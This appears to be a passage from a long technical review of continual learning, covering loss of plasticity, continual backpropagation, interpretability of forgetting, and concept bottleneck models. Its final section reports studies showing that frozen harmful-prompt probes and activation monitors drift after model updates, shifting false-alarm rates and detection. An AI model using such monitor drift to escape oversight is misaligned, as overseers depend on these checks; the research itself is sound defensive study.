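K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Interactivity is high when an agent's behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. No program can calculate K for every sequence, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity. They take the error of a predictor that stops learning now and subtract the error of the same predictor if it keeps learning. For the signal, a predictor frozen at +1 has an error of 2 per step, and one that repeats the last value has an error of 0.08, so continued learning reduces the error by 1.92 per step.

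Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. This result is weaker than it sounds because interactivity already measures the benefit of continued learning, so a frozen predictor scores zero by definition. The proof doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as sorting messages, would do worse if it stopped learning. They speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviours that are no more demanding, but they haven't shown this.

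They also tested the idea on an agent that observed only its own actions. It had to keep producing patterns that its predictor could learn but had not learned yet. With a deep linear network as its policy, whose layers only multiply and add, the agent continued to produce such patterns, and did much better with more layers. Performance collapsed when the policy used ReLU units, a standard component that outputs zero for negative inputs.

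### Networks that lose the ability to learn

That collapse looks like loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because it is a problem even when the network's old skills are no longer needed. For an agent that is supposed to learn forever, it may be more serious than forgetting.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough demonstration that networks can lose their ability to learn, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They took 1,000 classes of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and paired them to make up to half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures for 250 passes and was tested on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a falling score means the network is getting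 worse at learning. Its score reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, or worse, at every step size they tried.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise 5 classes of pictures, then 10, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was ahead at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes and finished 5% behind, so its earlier training had become a net disadvantage. Forgetting was not the cause, because the network kept training on the old classes.

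They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that developers also use to tune language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More surprisingly, when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The data a reinforcement learner receives depends on its own behaviour, so its training data can keep changing even when its environment stays the same.

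### Why plasticity declines

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks as they lost plasticity.

Some units stop responding to their inputs and are called dead. For example, a ReLU unit with weights of −1 and −2 and no constant term outputs zero for any pair of positive inputs. Its slope is zero there too, so gradient descent doesn't change its incoming weights, and it can't recover unless its inputs change. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and up to a quarter of its units died. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the share was about 60%.

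The weights also grow. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so a step size that is safe for the steep directions is too small for the rest.

Finally, the units become more alike. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer uses. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the layer's total variation, as measured by its singular values. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 99% and 1% give 1.06, so the layer starts the next task with little more than one useful pattern.

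These three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening the three measures. Scrambling the digits is also the kind of unnatural change that Kumar and colleagues criticize, since no real stream of data rearranges every pixel at once. That objection applies less to the results with the growing set of classes and the unchanging floor.

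### Continual backpropagation

Because a new network learns well, Dohare and colleagues tried to keep part of the network new. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, does the following for each example:

1. It trains the network in the usual way.
2. It adds 1 to the age of every unit and updates the unit's utility: u_new = 0.99 × u_old + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output, and the sum runs over the weights on its outgoing connections.
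3. In each layer, it counts the units whose age exceeds a maturity threshold, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, it takes the mature unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the total.

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02 contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, while one with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 contributes 1. The algorithm would replace the first. The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no immediate effect on the network's output. Its utility is therefore also zero, and without the maturity threshold the algorithm would replace it before it could learn anything.

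At a replacement rate of 0.0001, a layer with 1,000 eligible units renews about one unit every ten steps. The experiment with 100 classes used a rate ten times lower, so its last layer, which had 512 units, renewed about one every 200 steps. The network no longer lost plasticity and finished with 76% accuracy on all 100 classes. On the unchanging floor, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when the researchers combined the algorithm with a slight penalty on large weights.

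Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that sustained learning requires a random component as well as gradient descent. In the ImageNet experiment, an ordinary penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well on the scrambled digits, and it kept the ant's weights too small for the ant to settle on a good way of walking. The evidence for keeping weights small is about as strong as the evidence for adding randomness, and the best results came from methods that do both.

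The algorithm also doesn't prevent forgetting. After 500 steps without use, a unit's utility falls to less than 1% of what it was. A unit that recognises complaints about Christmas orders could look useless by spring, and the algorithm might replace it.

### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) began such a study by training models with the same general design as GPT on a series of languages and measuring how well they could still learn a Vietnamese task outside the series. Models of every size tested, from 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding those that represent individual tokens), lost plasticity.

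Larger models took longer to lose plasticity, but this time grew more slowly than the number of weights. If it grew with the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger would last only 10 times longer. Models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Unlike the ant, these models were not producing their own data.

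How far this applies to current products is uncertain. The 8-billion-weight model in Harrington and colleagues' comparison of learning methods is about 25 times larger than the largest of these, and commercial models can be much larger. Developers also replace commercial models every few months, often before anyone would notice a slow decline, but an agent meant to run for years would not have that protection.

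### Designs for a whole agent

Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, but it doesn't specify what an agent should learn. Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski set out a broader programme in 2022, the Alberta Plan for AI Research. Its twelve steps go from simple predictions using given features to complete agents that plan. The agent learns and plans at every moment, with limited computation for each and no special training period.

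One of the last steps is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", which Sutton presented more fully in 2025. A household robot built this way might first form a feature, such as whether a door is open. It would then set itself the subtask of opening doors and learn a way of acting, called an option, that achieves it. Next it would learn a model of what usually happens when it uses the option, so that it could plan a trip to the kitchen in terms of opening doors instead of moving individual joints. The robot would keep the features that helped it plan, drop others, and build new ones from those it kept. Every part would keep learning, and the robot would also learn a separate step size for each weight.

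Rafiee and Sutton describe the middle of this process, from subtasks to models, as a cycle in which actions and perception improve each other.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data, which limits it to roughly what people already know. They want agents to learn over long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than on a person's opinion of each answer. Rafiee and Sutton summarise the central argument this way: the data has to improve along with the agent, which is possible only if the agent gathers it. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks them. At the 2024 International Mathematical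 Olympiad, it kept training on variations of the problems while working on them. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach, because a program can check any formal proof and a failed attempt does no harm.

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a different design in March 2026, based on how children learn. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes its three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does when it predicts text. This works on a very large scale but can't distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, which reveals causes but takes an enormous number of attempts. System M controls both, using signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty to decide what to attend to, whether to explore, and which way of learning to use. Engineers currently make most of these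 decisions for AI systems.

Even in this proposal, System M stays fixed during an agent's life, much as Turing's learning machine had permanent rules for revising its temporary ones. A slower process, modelled on evolution, would improve System M over millions of simulated lifetimes, favouring agents that learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings. OaK leaves less fixed, because it also adjusts how fast each weight learns.

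Researchers have built parts of these designs but apparently no complete agent of either kind, so for now the case for them rests more on argument than on results. Sutton and others have tested the cycle of subtasks, options and models in small grid worlds, and continual backpropagation works on image tasks and a simulated ant. OaK needs deep networks that can keep learning reliably without end, which Dohare and colleagues were trying to make possible. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's design needs simulators that run faster than real time with realistic physics and social behaviour, new tests of learning ability, and a way to optimise System M at an unprecedented scale.

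### Could a large enough model make the world small?

Developers keep training larger models on more data. Perhaps this will eventually prepare a model for everything that comes up in an ordinary job, so that it can safely stop learning.

For some jobs this is clearly right. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, a problem isn't continual if some fixed setting of the weights is optimal. A calculator doesn't need to keep learning arithmetic, even though the world is vastly bigger than the calculator. In one of Dohare and colleagues' smallest experiments, a network with 5 hidden units had to imitate one with 100, so it could only follow the target approximately as the inputs changed. A large enough network could have copied the target exactly and then stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues may be right that no agent can hold its whole world, but a message sorter can do its job without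 holding all of it.

A better reply to the objection is that some jobs get harder as models improve. Fraudsters try one message after another until something gets through a filter, and they can use models as large as the filter's. A bigger frozen filter may take them longer to beat, but it won't change while they practise against it. People in markets and negotiations also adapt to whatever an agent does.

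The objection is stronger if the large model can adapt without changing its weights. A frozen language model that reads the last few values of the signal could repeat the latest one and get an error of 0.08, like the agent that kept learning. Its weights would supply a fixed rule for adapting to the values it reads. Sutton's side needs to show that real jobs eventually require more than such a rule can provide, and the experiments so far, on scrambled digits, grid worlds and simulated ants, don't compare frozen models that adapt this way with agents that keep updating their weights. The experiments do suggest that if a large model turns out to need new weights after years of training, it may by then have become worse at learning them.

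## The case for explaining a changing network from the inside

A network that never stops learning keeps changing, but researchers can look inside it at any moment and compare it with an earlier copy. Suppose the office's message sorter is such a network, and after a month of training on delivery questions it starts sending refund requests to the front desk. The manager can see from test scores that it has got worse at refunds, but not whether it has stopped recognising refund requests or still recognises them but no longer connects them to billing. If it still recognises them, retraining the last layer would fix the fault; otherwise, the office would have to teach it the skill again from old examples.

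Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to tell such cases apart by following individual features as the weights change. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting as a change in the geometry of those features.

### How a feature loses its place

For each input, a layer with two units produces two activations, which we can draw as a point on a plane. A feature is an arrow φ on that plane. An input that contains the feature to degree f adds f times the arrow, so the layer's activation is a sum:

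a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + ...

Later layers recover the amount of a feature by taking the dot product of the vector a with a readout vector r. In the sorter, φ₁ = (1, 0) might stand for "asks for a refund" and φ₂ = (0, 1) for "reports a fault". A message that demands a refund and briefly mentions a fault might produce a = (1, 0.5). The readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) then return the correct amounts, 1 and 0.5.

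Networks often hold more features than a layer has units, which researchers call superposition. It works because only a few features are active at once, but the arrows can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. Allocated capacity measures how far a feature has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)², summed over all features j, including i

With the two arrows above, the first feature's capacity is 1²/(1² + 0²) = 1, and so is the second's. Training can change an arrow by rotating or scaling it. If the second arrow rotates to (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the first becomes 0.6, and the first feature's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74, even though its arrow hasn't moved. The old refund readout now returns 0.6 for a message that only reports a fault.

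If the second arrow then shrinks to half its length, becoming (0.3, 0.4), the second feature's capacity drops from 0.74 to 0.41, while the first's recovers to 0.92. Masip and colleagues call this fading. A feature can also lose capacity when its arrow stays the same and an overlapping one grows.

The other way a network can forget is readout misalignment, which leaves capacity unchanged. Suppose both original arrows rotate together by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They are still at right angles, so each feature still has a capacity of 1. But the old refund readout, (1, 0), now returns minus the amount of fault, and the old fault readout returns the amount of refund. The sorter would make absurd decisions even though it had lost no information, and new readouts would restore its performance completely.

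Later layers can sometimes make up for lost capacity. In the example with (0.6, 0.8), the readout (1, −0.75) returns 1 for the first arrow and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second, so it separates them exactly, although it amplifies any noise by a quarter. Masip and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that later layers can't compensate because a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all others. Their claim does generally hold when a layer has more features than units, because no single readout can then cancel all the other features. So a fall in capacity is good evidence of permanent damage only in such a layer.

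### Which features survive a new task

To find out what moves the arrows, Masip and colleagues built a small model that encodes known features as arrows and combines them with a readout w for each task. One step of gradient descent on a new task changes the arrow of feature i by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼMᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the step size, and γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how much the new readout relies on feature j. Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's activation and the correct output. The bracket equals the average output error, with each example weighted by feature i's activation.

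In the best case, the old and new tasks use entirely different features. A feature that never appears in the new data has M and β of zero, so its arrow stays where it is. The two-weight model behaved the same way when its tasks had orthogonal inputs. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes this protection because it also weakens unused features.

In the worst case, the tasks share features but use them in conflicting ways. If a request for a refund counts towards one output in the old task and against a similar output in the new one, the bracket is large and training moves the arrow a long way. Training can also damage a feature that is irrelevant to the new task. Suppose new messages often mention refunds (M = 1) but the correct output doesn't depend on them (β = 0), no other feature is active, and the readout starts at (0.5, 0.5). The bracket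 is then 0.5, and a step size of 0.4 moves the refund arrow from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), which makes it 9% shorter and turns it by about 6 degrees.

A direction at right angles to w is safe because the readout ignores it. Each independent readout removes one safe direction, so a layer of 20 units with five independent readouts has 15 left.

In the experiments, a model with 20 units represented 80 features and was trained on five tasks in sequence, with each feature absent from 90% of the examples. When the tasks shared no features, the model forgot almost nothing. When they shared all of them, it lost 33% of its original performance if the features had opposite roles in different tasks, 36% if the roles were unrelated, and 21% if they were identical. Unrelated roles therefore caused slightly more forgetting than opposite ones, although conflict was singled out in the theory. Masip and colleagues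 suggest that this is because nothing in training maintains a feature that the current task doesn't use.

The 21% drop is surprising because tasks with identical roles should reinforce each other. They did, but the arrows grew so long that the old readouts misread them. A newly trained classifier recovered almost all of the lost performance. In an intermediate setting, where half the features were shared and their roles were unrelated, performance fell by 26% with the old readouts but by only 12% with new ones, so misalignment accounted for more than half of the apparent loss.

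Masip and colleagues found that forgetting got worse when they added layers, even though those layers only multiply and add, so the deeper model could compute nothing new. With shared features, the deeper versions lost nearly all their capacity. Even with separate features, they forgot somewhat, because arrows grew and the old readouts no longer fit them. Each arrow has its own weights in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model all features pass through the same later layers, so training on one feature changes the arrows of others that never appeared in the data. Real networks are deep, so the best case probably protects them much less than the one-layer equation implies.

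### Following features through a vision transformer

In a real network, researchers have to find the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder can find candidate features in one version of a network, but a second autoencoder fitted to a later version may split the activations differently, leaving no obvious way to match the two sets.

A crosscoder avoids this by analyzing all the saved versions of the network together. Researchers show every version the same image, and the crosscoder combines their activations into one shared list of features, only a few of them active. A separate decoder for each version then reconstructs that version's activations, using its own arrow for every feature. If feature 40 responds to asphalt, its five arrows show how five versions of the network represented asphalt.

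Masip and colleagues applied this to a small six-layer vision transformer. It learned CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, as five tasks of two classes each, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars. Each task had its own output layer. For each task, they followed the five features that best predicted the answer and that the output layer relied on most. They repeated the experiment four times.

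Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The directions of the important features didn't become much more crowded, so overlap was probably not the main cause. The vectors representing these features grew while the network learned a task and mostly shrank afterwards. To test whether misalignment with the output layers explained the loss, Masip and colleagues rebuilt each old output layer from the current vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, whose classes resemble those of the second, but helped the other tasks only marginally. They concluded that the shrinking caused most of the loss.

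The crosscoder also gave information that accuracy scores don't contain. Several of the features most important for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. These features stayed active in later tasks, where they predicted different things, which is close to the worst case in the small model.

Two further results show that this is far from a general account. Earlier layers gained capacity as the network learned new tasks, whereas previous studies had found that early layers stay fairly stable. When all ten classes shared one output layer, features overlapped more and faded less sharply. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary.

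The method also needs a saved copy of every version of the network and, as they used it, images from all five tasks. It can explain what happened to the office's refund feature only if the office kept every version of its network and the data from each task.

### Five fates of a concept

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked how much old information a network still contains after it learns something new. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a network just after it had learned a task and kept the autoencoder fixed. They then checked later versions of the network for the autoencoder's features, which they call concepts. They counted a concept as active if it exceeded its average activation on at least 5% of the task's images.

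After further training, they showed the network the old images again and sorted the concepts:

- **Retained** concepts are still active.
- **Seemingly deleted** concepts no longer are. Each of these then turns out to be recovered, decodable or lost.
- **Recovered** concepts become active again after a linear translation, one matrix and one constant vector fitted to turn the new activations back into the old ones.
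- **Decodable** concepts stay inactive after translation, but a simple classifier can still partly predict from the new activations which images contain them.
- **Lost** concepts fail both tests.

If the arrow for a refund feature in the message sorter had rotated, the feature would seem deleted at first, but the translation would recover it by rotating the arrow back.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes. The network was trained with plain gradient descent and with three methods that limit forgetting: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), distillation from the old network (Learning without Forgetting, or LwF), and a combination of replay and distillation (DER++).

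| Method | First task, before the second (%) | First task, after the second (%) | Second task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |

Plain gradient descent and EWC also had the highest shares of seemingly deleted concepts, but the translation recovered many of them. On a second set of images, hardly any concepts remained deleted after translation with LwF. A more flexible, nonlinear translation did no better overall, which suggests that most of the recoverable change was linear. When the network learned ten tasks in a row, more old concepts disappeared with each task. The missing concepts also became harder to decode with plain gradient descent and DER++, but hardly any harder with LwF.

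The comparison of EWC with DER++ is more puzzling, because EWC lost 26 points on the first task and DER++ lost 8, yet classifiers could detect the missing concepts better in networks trained with EWC. Filus and colleagues infer that DER++ mainly preserves a network's outputs, while EWC and LwF preserve more of its internal organisation. This may be right, but they tested only the concepts that had disappeared, which differed between methods. DER++ lost fewer concepts than EWC, and those may have been harder to detect in the first place.

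No concept met Filus and colleagues' definition of lost, but the definition required an F1 score of exactly zero. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects, and it is zero only if the classifier finds no true cases. If a concept appears in 10% of images, tossing a coin for each image gives an F1 of about 0.17, so even a concept that had vanished would probably count as decodable. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't absolute and that a very low score may mean only marginal recovery. Their evidence that much of the old information survives comes from the translation, which also restored most of the lost accuracy on old tasks.

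This result can be consistent with the vision transformer study, in which Masip and colleagues blamed fading and could repair only one task, because a faded feature can still be readable. In the two-feature example, if the second arrow stays at right angles to the first and shrinks by half, a readout twice as long recovers it exactly. Filus and colleagues fitted their translation to thousands of old images, so it could learn to stretch faded features, whereas Masip and colleagues built their repaired output layer from a handful of arrows. The networks and tasks also differed. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same network to find out how much of this fading is reversible.

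### Weak features in crowded layers

A network might overwrite some features and keep others in the same layer. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) studied this using artificial data whose features were all known. One fixed random network turned combinations of 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and another assigned each combination to one of 25 classes. A third network learned the classes, one task after another, with replay. All its information passed through a layer of 9 units, or 5 in another version, so its features had to overlap.

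They tracked two quantities for each feature. Strength, R, is the length of its arrow. Superposition, S, adds up the squared lengths of the other arrows as projected onto its direction. Together these give the allocated capacity from the earlier formula:

C = R²/(R² + S)

With R = 1 and S = 0.36, C is 0.74, as before. With R = 0.5 and the same S, C is 0.25/0.61, or 0.41. So the two groups of researchers were measuring closely related quantities.

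Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation for how fast a feature gains or loses strength, given its current strength, its overlap with other features (superposition) and the time since it first appeared. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest. Strong features lost strength more slowly even when they overlapped heavily, and features became more stable with time. This suggests that the features with the least capacity tend to lose more of it, which would make the decline self-reinforcing.

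Overlap also grew as the network learned more tasks, apart from a brief dip at the start of each one. When each input contained fewer active features, the features overlapped more, but their arrows also tended to be longer, so more overlap didn't always mean more forgetting. This suggests that the office should first check features that are both weak and overlapped, such as one for a rare kind of complaint, and replay examples that contain them.

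No two tasks in this study shared features, so the one-layer equation would predict no damage from new examples. Damage still occurred in the study's three-layer encoder, which fits the finding about depth. But the study measured the length of arrows and didn't establish how closely that length tracks accuracy. The fitted equation also varied from run to run, although the main pattern stayed the same.

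### Networks built to stay readable

Developers can also give the network named features so that they don't have to search for them. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts such as "yellow crown" or "webbed feet". Then, for each class, it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. People can read this last step much as they read the four-word message sorter.

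*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to networks that learn new classes over time. When new classes arrive, a language model proposes concepts for them, and a model trained on images and text scores how well each new image matches each concept. The network learns to reproduce those scores, while a penalty keeps its scores for old concepts close to their earlier values.

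Because the method stores no old images, it also has to create stand-ins for old classes. It takes images of the most similar new class and shifts their features by the difference between the two class averages. If a new image has features (3, 5), its class average is (2, 4) and the old class average is (7, 1), the stand-in is (8, 2). Keeping concepts stable helped little until the last layer had these examples of how old classes used them. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, average accuracy over ten learning phases was 26.2% without either technique, 26.3% with only the penalty on concepts, 68.2% with only the stand-ins, and 68.8% with both.

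This readability reduces accuracy. The table compares the method with the best black-box result that Javadi and colleagues list for each setting. "Pretrained" networks had already learned from a large collection of other images. The other networks learned their features only from the first group of classes.

| Setting (ten phases) | CI-CBM (%) | Best black-box method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species, pretrained transformer | 88.0 | 91.1 |
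| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, not pretrained | 60.5 | 68.2 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet, not pretrained | 66.2 | 75.4 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, transformer, not pretrained | 54.6 | 75.5 |

Javadi and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of black-box models, which is fair for the results on birds but not really for those in the last row.

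A newer method reduces the drawback somewhat. In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a concept may be named too late for the model to learn it from earlier examples. If "webbed feet" is introduced with the geese, the developer has already discarded the duck examples that could have helped to teach it. Their method keeps averages from which it can work out what the discarded examples would have taught.

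The image-and-text model describes each image by a vector u and each concept by a vector e, and scores the concept as u·e. Before discarding the images, the method stores the average product of each network feature z with u. Suppose this average is (0.2, 0.5) for one feature, and the new concept's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The average product of z and the concept score is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52, exactly what the developer would get by going back to every image. The method can therefore train the concept as if it still had the images.

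The method averaged 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten phases, compared with 68.9% for CI-CBM on the same features. On bird images, it found 48.5% of the old images that best matched newly named concepts, compared with 23.0%. But Ji and colleagues compared it only with other readable methods, so they don't show how much of the gap to black-box models remains.

They also give a good example of what a readable decision doesn't explain. In one picture, a prothonotary warbler has a yellow crown. The concept "yellow crown" adds 0.63 to the score for that species and subtracts 1.19 from the score for the hooded warbler, and the network identifies the bird correctly. In another picture, of a hooded warbler, the network gives "yellow crown" an even higher score and names the wrong species. Anyone can see that the concept contributed to the mistake, but the reason the network detected a yellow crown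 is in the lower layers, which are unreadable.

The last layer can also use a concept in a way its name doesn't suggest. If the network consistently scores webbed feet too low in ducks, the last layer can use that error to tell ducks from geese. Ji and colleagues penalise this. A weak penalty reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but a strong one lowered accuracy on birds by about 12 points.

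Both methods also freeze the layers that produce the features, either from the start or after learning the first group of classes, and change only what follows those layers. The methods are useful to an office that can accept frozen features, but they don't show that a network can stay readable when all its weights keep changing.

### If the assumptions fail

All this work treats features as directions. If a feature needs several dimensions, allocated capacity can mislead. Masip and colleagues give days of the week as an example. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle on a plane. Treated as seven separate directions, each day would have a capacity of 2/7, or about 0.29, which looks like severe interference even though the network could still read the day from the circle. Information that a linear test misses may also survive in a nonlinear form. The nonlinear translation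 found little of it in ResNet18, but larger networks may differ.

A crosscoder also assumes that each feature keeps its meaning as the network changes. It gives each feature one activation per image for all versions of the network, so it can show that a feature's arrow has moved but can't easily show that its meaning has changed. If the sorter's refund feature gradually began to include requests for exchanges, the crosscoder might split the feature in two or blur the meanings. Autoencoders can also find different features when only the random starting point changes, and Masip and colleagues haven't tested how much this affects their results.

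The networks in the three studies of forgetting were also small, with at most about 11 million weights, and those trained on real images learned no more than ten tasks, with clear boundaries between them. Some of the concept bottleneck models were larger or learned in 20 phases, but they worked from frozen features. A language model that learns from a continuous stream of messages has far more features and no task boundaries at which to save a copy. The arithmetic of arrows and readouts would still apply wherever features are linear, but the finding that most forgetting is hidden might not. If it doesn't, retraining a last layer will restore much less, and developers will need to keep old examples. Autoencoders and probes fitted to one version may also fail on the next, a separate problem that is more pressing for a system that changes every day.

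As in the two-weight model, even a perfect list of features wouldn't be enough to predict the next change. In the equation for Δφ, the readout and the arrows are inside the network, but M and β describe the data the network is about to receive. Ecological psychologists begin their objection with this dependence on incoming data.

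## Whether an explanation survives the next update

Suppose the office's investigators find the arrow for refund requests inside the message sorter and fit a probe that reads it. That night the sorter trains on the day's corrections. By morning its weights have changed but the probe hasn't, so the investigators no longer know what the probe is reading.

### A probe that stays still while the feature turns

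The refund arrow is initially (1, 0). The probe takes the dot product of each activation with (1, 0), so a message that clearly asks for a refund scores 1. If training rotates the arrow by an angle θ without changing its length, the same message scores cos θ.

The turn weakens the signal but not the noise around it. A common measure of a probe's quality is AUC, the probability that a random refund request reads higher than a random message of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. If the readings of both groups form bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, then

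AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A turn multiplies d by cos θ. For a probe that starts with an AUC of 0.90:

| Turn | Reading of a clear refund request | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 |
| 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 60 degrees | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0.50 |

The sorter may work as well as before. If the readout in the layer that picks the department turned along with the arrow, that layer still recovers the full amount, and refund requests still go to billing. Test scores stay the same, but the claim that the sorter represents refund requests along (1, 0) is now false.

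Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured such turns in four language models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos fitted each probe to a base model, which has only had its initial training, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

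The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but this angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe found, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the cosines. Part of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

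### Good rankings and bad alarms

AUC measures only the order of the readings, but anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds at which probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. In another test, AUC again hardly changed, but a probe fitted to the instruction-tuned model caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the next release and only 36.5% after it.

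Suppose readings for harmless messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so 1% exceed it. If an update raises all readings by 1.3, 15% of the harmless ones exceed the threshold, but AUC stays the same because the order of the messages doesn't change.

False alarms at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target and required no new labels. Resetting didn't always restore detection, because the updated model sometimes separated the prompts slightly less well at that rate.

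*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses in AUC. Duan fitted probes to models with 2 and 7 billion weights and tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. After quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

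Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Duan read a single token at six fixed layers and counted all six, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim averaged over several tokens and reported layers where probes had worked well before the update. Two of Duan's seven fine-tuning conditions also directly retrained how the model handles personal information. Newly fitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared.

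### A good reading of a feature the model no longer uses

An explanation can also fail while its probe still works. Suppose the refund arrow stays at (1, 0), but training changes the billing readout from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The probe still reads 1 for a refund request, but the request no longer affects the billing score.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a milder case in a 7-billion-weight Olmo model during reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy at recalling obligations from its input fell from 0.590 to 0.510 at a load of ten. Probe accuracy for the same information showed no trend. Someone relying only on the probe would have missed that the model was getting worse at using the information, although the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

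*Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which had gone through instruction tuning and similar steps. Probes trained on the base models worked almost as well on the post-trained versions at the positions of the text itself, but they transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. Post-training had therefore reorganised how the models read out what they represented. This means a probe that passes its test in the middle of a message may be a poor guide to the decision at the end.

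To detect this failure, the office has to intervene. It can subtract the refund arrow from the activations and see whether refund requests still go to billing. If they do, the feature no longer explains the decision, no matter how accurately the probe detects it. The office would have to repeat this test after each update.

### Autoencoders, steering vectors and circuits

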